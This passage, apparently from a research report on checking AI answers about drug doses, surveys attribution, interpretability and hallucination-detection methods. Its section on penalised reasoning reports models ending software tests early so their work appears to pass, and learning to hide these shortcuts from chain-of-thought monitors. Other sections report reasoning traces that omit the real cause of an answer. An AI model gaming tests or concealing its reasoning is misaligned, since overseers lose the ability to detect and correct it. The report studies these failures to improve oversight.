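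There is some evidence about why a model may cite a document that doesn't support its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied hidden states from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Much depended on whether the document named the same person or thing as the question. The hidden state at the answer was not among the most influential. At least in this small model, the choice to cite may therefore happen alongside answering rather than follow from it. In the dose case, the model might cite section 4 simply because it mentions dorvacillin.

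### Removing passages and measuring the effect

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests which parts of the supplied text led the model to make a claim, rather than relying on the model's own citations. It splits the text into pieces, usually sentences, deletes a random subset of them, and computes how likely the model is to generate the same claim from the rest. It then repeats this with other subsets.

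Let vᵢ be 1 if piece *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the probability of the claim given the pieces that remain. ContextCite converts this probability to log-odds, which can take any value, and approximates them with a linear model:

g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of piece *i*. It estimates how much the presence of that piece raises the log-odds of the claim. The method chooses the weights by LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty:

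Σⱼ [g(v⁽ʲ⁾) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ⁽ʲ⁾]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here *j* counts the random subsets, and a larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. Having few nonzero weights suits the problem because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 extra runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn (*leave-one-out*) would take 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with 32 to 256 runs per claim. Each run only scores existing text, which is quicker than writing a new answer.

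Suppose the hospital's software fetched three passages for the dorvacillin question: section 4 of the guideline, a ward dosing sheet and a leaflet on side effects. With so few, the engineers can simply remove each in turn. These numbers are invented:

| Passages supplied | Probability of "500 mg" | Log-probability | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Without section 4 (the cited passage) | 0.89 | −0.12 | 2.09 |
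| Without the dosing sheet | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Without the leaflet | 0.91 | −0.09 | 2.31 |

If the effects add up, section 4 scores about 0.1, the dosing sheet 3.6 and the leaflet −0.1. LASSO would probably set the two small scores to zero. The cited passage had almost no effect, and the number depended on the dosing sheet, which gives 500 mg as the usual dose for adults with healthy kidneys. The two documents agree on this drug, but they may disagree on others.

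The result would be different if the model could take 500 mg from either section 4 or the dosing sheet. Removing only one of them would then change little, so leave-one-out would give both a score near zero. ContextCite removes random parts of the context, so it sometimes removes both. If the log-odds are 2.2 with at least one of the two passages and −1.4 with neither, the linear model gives each passage a weight of about 1.8 before the penalty shrinks it.

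In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal mattered most. One alternative uses the model's *attention weights*, which measure how strongly it draws on each earlier token. These did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. However, they require far fewer runs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations, lists 64 runs for ContextCite and one for attention. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

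### Why removal can miss a claim from memory

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a claim to have come from the model's memory if no passage scores highly. Abbas and colleagues tested this use of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The result rests on only 35 claims from memory in one model, but it has a plausible explanation. Deleting a passage doesn't make the model choose between the passage and its memory. If the model already associates dorvacillin with 500 mg, that number stays likely after the deletion, even if the model originally took it from the passage.

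The best detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested compare the model's predictions at the number with and without the passages. Their own version needs two scoring runs and had a mean AUROC of 0.79. But it mostly detects whether the model can recall the number without the passages, not whether the model relied on recall for its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passage.

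At best, 45% of this detector's flags were correct, and Abbas and colleagues consider it too inaccurate to act on. That judgment depends partly on how bad a missed claim is. If a missed claim is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold is one half when the two errors are equally bad and one sixth when a missed claim is five times as bad. At that five-to-one ratio, Abbas and colleagues did find flagging worthwhile on the largest Qwen model, but only when the detector flagged 35% of the model's claims. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting would struggle to check that many.

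Changing the number is the better test for the hospital, and any customer of a closed model can run it. The engineers would have to change every copy of the number, including those in headings. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the passages' titles, which roughly doubled their measured rates. To learn which passage the model used, the engineers could put 300 mg in section 4 and 400 mg in the dosing sheet, although the conflict might change the model's behaviour.

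One repetition is not enough to establish whether an AI search system will consistently cite a source. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of citations in AI search, regenerated 120 answers and found that in 15% of them the system changed whether it cited a particular source.

A model that passes the test will also repeat whatever errors its documents contain. One of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested dated the first iPhone to 1967 because the edited passages did. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with things like heroin and bowling balls. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence, and telling them to be sceptical helped only a little.

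### Tracing a claim to the training data

If the number did come from memory, the hospital might want to know which training documents it came from. One way to look for them is exact-match search. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches the training text for word-for-word matches to parts of an answer and shows the matching documents within seconds.

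A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. For example, "500 mg every 12 hours" probably appears in thousands of documents about other drugs. The search also misses documents that state the same fact in different words, so finding no match doesn't prove that the model invented the claim. The tool is most informative for long or unusual wording, such as a sentence copied from one web page.

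*Influence functions* address the cause directly. They estimate how the probability of a claim would change if one training document *z* had counted slightly more during training:

influence(z) ≈ ∇log p(claim)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that text more likely. H describes the curvature of the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Roughly, a document has a high positive influence if training on it also makes the claim more likely. Influence scores can find paraphrases that an exact text search would miss.

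H is far too big to compute exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* also cites work from 2025 and 2026 that differentiates through the training process. Properly confirming an estimate would require retraining the model without the document, which is rarely affordable.

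A customer of a closed model can use neither approach. Exact-match search needs the training text, and influence functions need both that text and the model's parameters. Switching to a model with downloadable parameters may not help, because many developers release those without the training data. The vendor could run either analysis itself, but the hospital would have to trust the result.

### Cost, access and what a reviewer can check

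| Method | Extra work per claim | Access needed | What a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation with a quote | Very little | The supplied documents | Whether the passage exists and supports the claim |
| Changing the number | One new answer per repetition | Ability to edit the documents | Whether the answer follows the documents |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 scoring runs | Probabilities for a chosen text | Which passages make the claim more likely |
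| Comparison with and without passages | Two scoring runs | Probabilities for a chosen text | Whether the model already knew the number |
| Exact-match search | One search, taking seconds | The full training text | Whether the same wording was in the training data |
| Influence functions | Gradients for every document considered | Model parameters and training text | The top-ranked documents, but not the ranking itself |

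According to Abbas and colleagues, closed frontier models don't expose the probabilities that the two scoring methods need. Engineers could estimate them by querying the model repeatedly with each subset of passages, but ten answers for each of 32 subsets would mean generating 320 answers per claim.

A hospital with a closed model can therefore realistically use quotes and the changed-number test. It can include a quote with every answer, but it would probably run the changed-number test on a sample of drugs before launch and again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

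## The model's own account and the evidence inside it

The changed-number test can show that a dose came from the model's memory, but not why the model answered instead of declining. To find out, engineers can read what the model writes about its reasoning or examine the hidden states from which it computed the answer. Reading the model's account is quick and needs no special tools. Examining hidden states requires the model's parameters and much more work, but it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately.

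### Reasoning traces, summaries and later explanations

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the dose question, it might begin "The patient has kidney failure, so I should check section 4." Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, including those of the answer, so the trace can influence the answer. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the trace, because the model can also carry information from the question to the answer through its hidden states.

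Users often see only a summary of the trace. *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, complains that Google replaced the detailed reasoning of its Gemini models with a summary and returns the original only in encrypted form. The summary may misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent the computation. A hospital that receives only summaries can't check them against the trace.

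The pharmacist could also ask afterwards why the answer was 500 mg. The model would then write a new text, and ordinary training does little to reward it for describing its earlier computation correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case in Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which justifies the answer but does not faithfully explain how the model reached it.

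### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need a known influence on the answer, so they add one. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint pointing to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint. Because models sometimes change their answers even without a hint, a careful tester also repeats the question without one.

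Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports such a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hint in about a quarter of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. These results show that a reader can't rule out an influence just because the trace doesn't mention it. They don't mean that three quarters of Claude's ordinary traces were unfaithful, since most questions contain no planted hint. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

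A hospital that can read the full traces could run its own version of this test. Its engineers might add "the ward usually orders 750 mg" to the question and see whether the dose changes. If the dose changes but the trace cites only the patient's kidney function, the trace has left out the cause.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, published in March 2026 by a company that studies the internals of AI models, asks when a model settles on its answer. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each trace at many points and tried to determine the final answer in three ways:

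- A probe predicted it from the hidden states.
- An added instruction forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the trace so far and guessed.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer scored well above chance from the start of the trace, while the outside reader lagged behind. On one history question, the probe was highly confident before the question had finished. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through the options several times. Goodfire calls this *performative* reasoning, but does not mean that the model intends to deceive.

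On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder, multi-step questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. The text seems to have tracked the computation much better there. A question about a drug dose that a model answers from memory is closer to the easy recall questions, so its trace may be less informative.

In a further test, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved only 33%, with no loss of accuracy. Expressions such as "Wait" were half as common in responses where the probe was highly confident, but individual ones did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. A trace with many such expressions is therefore some evidence that the answer is uncertain, but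 the expressions don't show which step was uncertain.

A probe may predict a model's answer from an early hidden state even if that state didn't cause the answer. In their 2026 conference paper *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso therefore altered the hidden states as well as reading them. They conclude that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

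### When training penalises the reasoning

Traces can still help catch bad behaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by OpenAI in which a model sometimes ended software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. When OpenAI penalised reasoning about cheating in another model, that model still cheated, though less often, and stopped writing about it.

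Google later ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

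If shortcuts increased by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely made the model mention them less often.

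These shortcuts let the model earn a reward without doing the task properly, which is different from stating a false dose, but the same pressure could plausibly affect hallucinations. If a vendor penalised phrases such as "I am guessing" because they alarm customers, the model might keep guessing but stop saying so.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that reasoning traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. It studies models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what that reasoning contains. Either ability could make it easier for a model to leave an important step out of its trace. Better prediction of ordinary text and some architectural changes made models better at solving problems without a trace, while reinforcement learning (training by rewards)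 and model-generated training data could increase their control over the trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

Some researchers are trying to train models to write more faithful traces. *Drop the Act*, another 2026 conference paper, trains a probe to detect reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer, then uses it to filter the reasoning during reinforcement learning. This should shorten the traces, but the Google result suggests that training might also teach the model to evade the probe.

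### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model's written reasoning can omit the cause of its answer, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's hidden states. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. This may be partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of features:

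x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. There are many more features than there are numbers in *x*, but for any one token nearly all the activities are zero. The SAE learns its directions by minimising

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ × (number of nonzero aⱼ)

where SAE(x) is the reconstructed hidden state. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. If these are all about antibiotics, they might call it "antibiotic", but the label is only their interpretation.

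They can test the label by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

If adding the "antibiotic" direction makes the model write about antibiotics, the feature has a causal effect consistent with its label.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to test whether a model's activations indicate when it lacks facts about something. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each SAE feature, they then subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did.

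Some features separated the two groups well across all four types, and the best of these were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these, as expected.

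They then steered the chat version of the model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. When they altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before.

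Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the reason. Later layers normally use the hidden state at a name to retrieve facts about the named entity. Strengthening the "unknown" feature weakened this connection, even for famous names. However, the added vector was large, about twice as long as the hidden state.

### How a familiar name leads to an invention

Lindsey and colleagues traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in for the model that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. They then calculated, one prompt at a time, how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token. They drew the results as an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and their effects as arrows, then removed weak connections and manually grouped related features. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they treated it as a hypothesis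 about the original model and tested it by changing features in that model.

They started with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model declined to answer. Comparing this with other prompts gave the following account:

1. Features that respond to almost any user's question activate "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this tendency.
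3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the tendency to decline, and the model answers "Basketball".
4. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the "known answer" features can still become active. The model then gives a plausible answer that may be false.

In the example of the last case, the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, none of these features were active, and the model declined to answer.

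To check that the features caused these answers, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened some and weakened others:

| Question | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | The model invented an answer |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | The model sometimes gave an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
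| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | The model declined once the change was large enough |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | The model did not decline |

The last row doesn't fit the account well. The other effects generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Still, two research groups found similar features in different models and could cause or prevent invented answers by changing those features, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

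A well-known drug's name could cause the same error as Karpathy's name. The drug's name appears in thousands of documents, but its dose for patients with kidney failure may appear in very few. The familiar name could suppress the model's tendency to decline to answer, and the model would then give a plausible dose.

### False claims that look like recall

The features described so far track whether the model has facts about a name, not whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference. A model may write that Barack Obama studied in Chicago or that he was born there. The study treats the first claim as true and the second as false, but both could come from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago.

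The researchers collected 12,293 answers from each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked the connection from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a false answer an *associated* hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and *unassociated* otherwise.

In LLaMA-3-8B, methods that use internal signals or measure confidence could usually separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated hallucinations, the AUROCs were only about 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline, the model did so for 82% of the unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of the associated ones.

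Associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones, so about three in ten false answers were associated. Among the least viewed subjects, about one in a hundred false answers was associated. A hospital asks many questions about common drugs, so associated hallucinations may be more common there than in a test on obscure names.

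If 500 mg is dorvacillin's usual dose in patients with healthy kidneys, the model may strongly associate the drug with that number. Answering "500 mg" for a patient with kidney failure would then look like ordinary recall. Internal signals would probably be even less useful if the model correctly copied 500 mg from the outdated guideline, since its computation might be the same as when copying from a current one.

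### Comparing written reasoning with the computation

Attribution graphs can sometimes show whether a written explanation is faithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, a calculation it can't easily do, and told it that the user had got 4. The model's written calculation gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation ended at those instead. A hint test would have detected the influence, but the graph also indicated how the model used the hint.

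The researchers also gave the model a medical case, in which a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The prompt called for one more symptom to ask about, and the model's answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active, and the pregnancy and blood pressure features contributed most to that activity. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

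A doctor could use this kind of explanation because it shows which findings led to the question, but the case was a textbook one. In another example, a man had symptoms of heart failure and the model chose to ask about chest pain. That was a good question, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They warn that such case studies don't justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert.

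### Labour and access

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. When the method worked, a trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, and testing that understanding could take longer. If failed attempts take as long, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours of specialist work. Anthropic similarly estimated a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, which are far shorter than a question with several pages of guidelines attached. It added that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

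Access is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. A hospital that uses a closed model can't run the software on that model and would again depend on the vendor.

Newer methods try to reduce the labour by translating hidden states into words. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described *activation oracles*, language models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. An engineer could ask an oracle whether the hidden state at "500" contains anything about kidney failure. The reply would be quick and readable, but the oracle can also hallucinate. The engineer would still need to test the reply by changing the hidden state.

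A developer can also build a model to be interpretable from the start. In February 2026, the American start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an open model that computes its predictions largely through concepts people can inspect and adjust. This design reduces the need for a separately trained stand-in, but a hospital would have to adopt that model and accept its accuracy on doses. The hospital's engineers would also have to test the labels, because a concept labelled "kidney failure" might respond to any mention of a hospital patient.

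## Checking a claim by asking again and by looking it up

A hospital that uses a closed model can't read the model's hidden states, but it can ask the model the same question again, ask how sure it is, or compare the answer with documents and rules. These checks can all work from text alone, but they differ in what they show the pharmacist and which errors they miss.

### Sampling several answers

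When a model has no firm basis for a dose, the random choice of tokens can produce a different number each time. SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, uses this variation to score each sentence of an answer. Software asks the question several more times and compares the sentence with each new answer. *BEACON* (2026), which combines many such signals, lists three kinds of comparison: shared words, similar meaning and the probability of a contradiction. The last comes from a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence's score is then the average probability of contradiction:

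score(s) = (1/N) Σₙ P(answer n contradicts s)

Suppose the assistant answers the dorvacillin question without documents and displays 500 mg. Ten more answers give 500 mg six times, 250 mg three times and 750 mg once. Four of the ten contradict the displayed dose, so it scores about 0.4. The correct dose, 250 mg, would have scored about 0.7 because seven answers contradict it. The score alone could mislead the pharmacist, but the conflicting answers would be useful because they include the correct dose.

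*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "500 mg twice a day" joins "500 mg every 12 hours".
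3. Divide the size of each group by ten to estimate its probability pₖ.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 give

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give log 10, or about 2.30. The result applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so the pharmacist would see 0.90 next to both 500 mg and 250 mg.

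The standard version also uses the model's token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this text-only version performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and open models that are now several generations old, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Some false alarms came from how the method grouped answers. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers when the model was asked when a television service launched.

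One method for checking a longer text splits it into claims and has a language model write questions that each claim would answer. It then samples three new answers to each question and averages the entropies across questions. A treatment plan containing ten claims, with two questions each, would require 60 new answers.

### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for *confabulations*, false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If the assistant reads the 2021 guideline, all ten answers will probably be 500 mg, twice the safe dose, and H will be 0, the safest possible score. SelfCheckGPT would find no contradiction either.

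*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes *self-consistent errors*. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors across four open models, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. That gap follows almost from the definition, since every sample agrees on a self-consistent error. The more informative finding is that, as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that better models still make.

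*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all ten or more sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62.

Part of this failure probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They put answers together when their *embeddings*, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, were similar enough. But two sentences that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings. On a task of reading amounts from handwritten cheques, this grouping gave an AUROC of 0.50, while a version that kept the small differences between embeddings reached 0.77, so the answers must have varied in ways that the grouping erased. A hospital that tries this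 method should extract the doses and compare them as numbers.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared detectors on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five samples per question. On answers based on retrieved documents, the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, while semantic entropy had 0.51 to 0.61. Neither method is accurate enough to decide on its own which doses a pharmacist can leave unchecked.

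Errors in long answers can also be harder to detect by asking again, because a model continues from what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from four small Qwen3 models and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. If the assistant wrongly says that the liver clears dorvacillin, it may then repeat an unadjusted dose with little variation. Asking about the dose in a new conversation would probably reduce this effect.

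The hospital could also ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model is therefore a promising check on claims made from memory, but it would help less if both models read the same outdated guideline.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model to state the probability that its answer is right takes much less computation. One way to measure the accuracy of these probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For example, an answer with a stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

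ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The questions were unusual, though. A quarter had answers that the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

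Newer models are not reliably calibrated either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions by searching, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. A hospital can't assume that a model calibrated on one task will also be calibrated on questions about drug doses.

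It could measure the gap on its own questions and display "82%" whenever the model outputs 98%. But in the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so nearly every dose would have about the same corrected number, and the pharmacist still wouldn't know which ones to check.

A model's confidence also depends on how the software asks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. This takes one extra call, and the pharmacist still sees only a percentage, not what might be wrong.

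### Looking up each claim

Resampling and stated confidence depend on what the model already contains or has just read. Claim-level verification brings in outside evidence, so it could find the manufacturer's 2024 warning. Two early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), established the basic procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. In SAFE, it also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone. "Its limit is 500 mg" becomes "Dorvacillin's limit in kidney failure is 500 mg every 12 hours".
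3. Software looks for evidence. FActScore uses a fixed source such as Wikipedia, while SAFE searches the web.
4. A language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

Both systems were built to grade models, so they score an answer by the share of its claims that have support. That score would be dangerous in a hospital, because an answer with nine claims would still get 89% if only the dose were wrong. A pharmacist needs to see whether the dose itself is supported, and the passage used to check it.

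The procedure is slow because a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls, as Obeso and colleagues point out. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36 searches per answer for FActScore and 107 for SAFE, compared with about three for its own system. That system groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds.

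Every system tested accepted many unsupported claims. On a set of human-labelled answers, SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported claims, FActScore 47% and EAVer 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, without search, accepted 42%. If one of these systems did not flag a dose, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the dose was supported.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) got a much better result for VeriScore, a similar system that skips claims nobody could verify. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it had accepted and rejected equal numbers of claims, it would have accepted only about 4% of the unsupported ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues put the figure for the same system at 50%. The hand-labelled claims came from versions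 of one small model, whose errors may have been easier to catch.

VeriScore could wrongly reject many claims because it treats a claim with no evidence like a false one. Its results therefore depend heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A hospital should display "no evidence found" and "this source gives 250 mg" as different warnings, because only the second gives the pharmacist a specific reason to stop the order.

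### Comparing the answer with supplied documents

A *groundedness checker* skips the search and compares the answer with the documents the assistant received. It can use a small NLI model or a language model as the judge. A good one would flag 750 mg and show the guideline's 500 mg beside it, but it would still pass the outdated 500 mg. Numbers need particular care, since the automated checker that Abbas and colleagues tested apparently missed a changed figure in the passage.

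*HalluScan* (2026) notes that a language model used as a judge to detect hallucinations may itself hallucinate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested six recent judges on five types of hallucination. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 percentage points, and GPT-6 Sol's by 16. On one type, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time even when its stated confidence was as high as 95%.

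A judge model can approve a bad answer even when it is given the correct one. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 142 answers to rare clinical cases that doctors had marked as failures. Each judge received the case, the correct diagnosis and the full answer, including its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialised medical model, approved every one for which it gave a valid score. These judges are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do much better. The researchers suspect that fluent reasoning swayed the judges. If so, a hospital might get stricter verdicts by giving its judge only the claim and the passage to check it against.

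### Checking an answer against written rules

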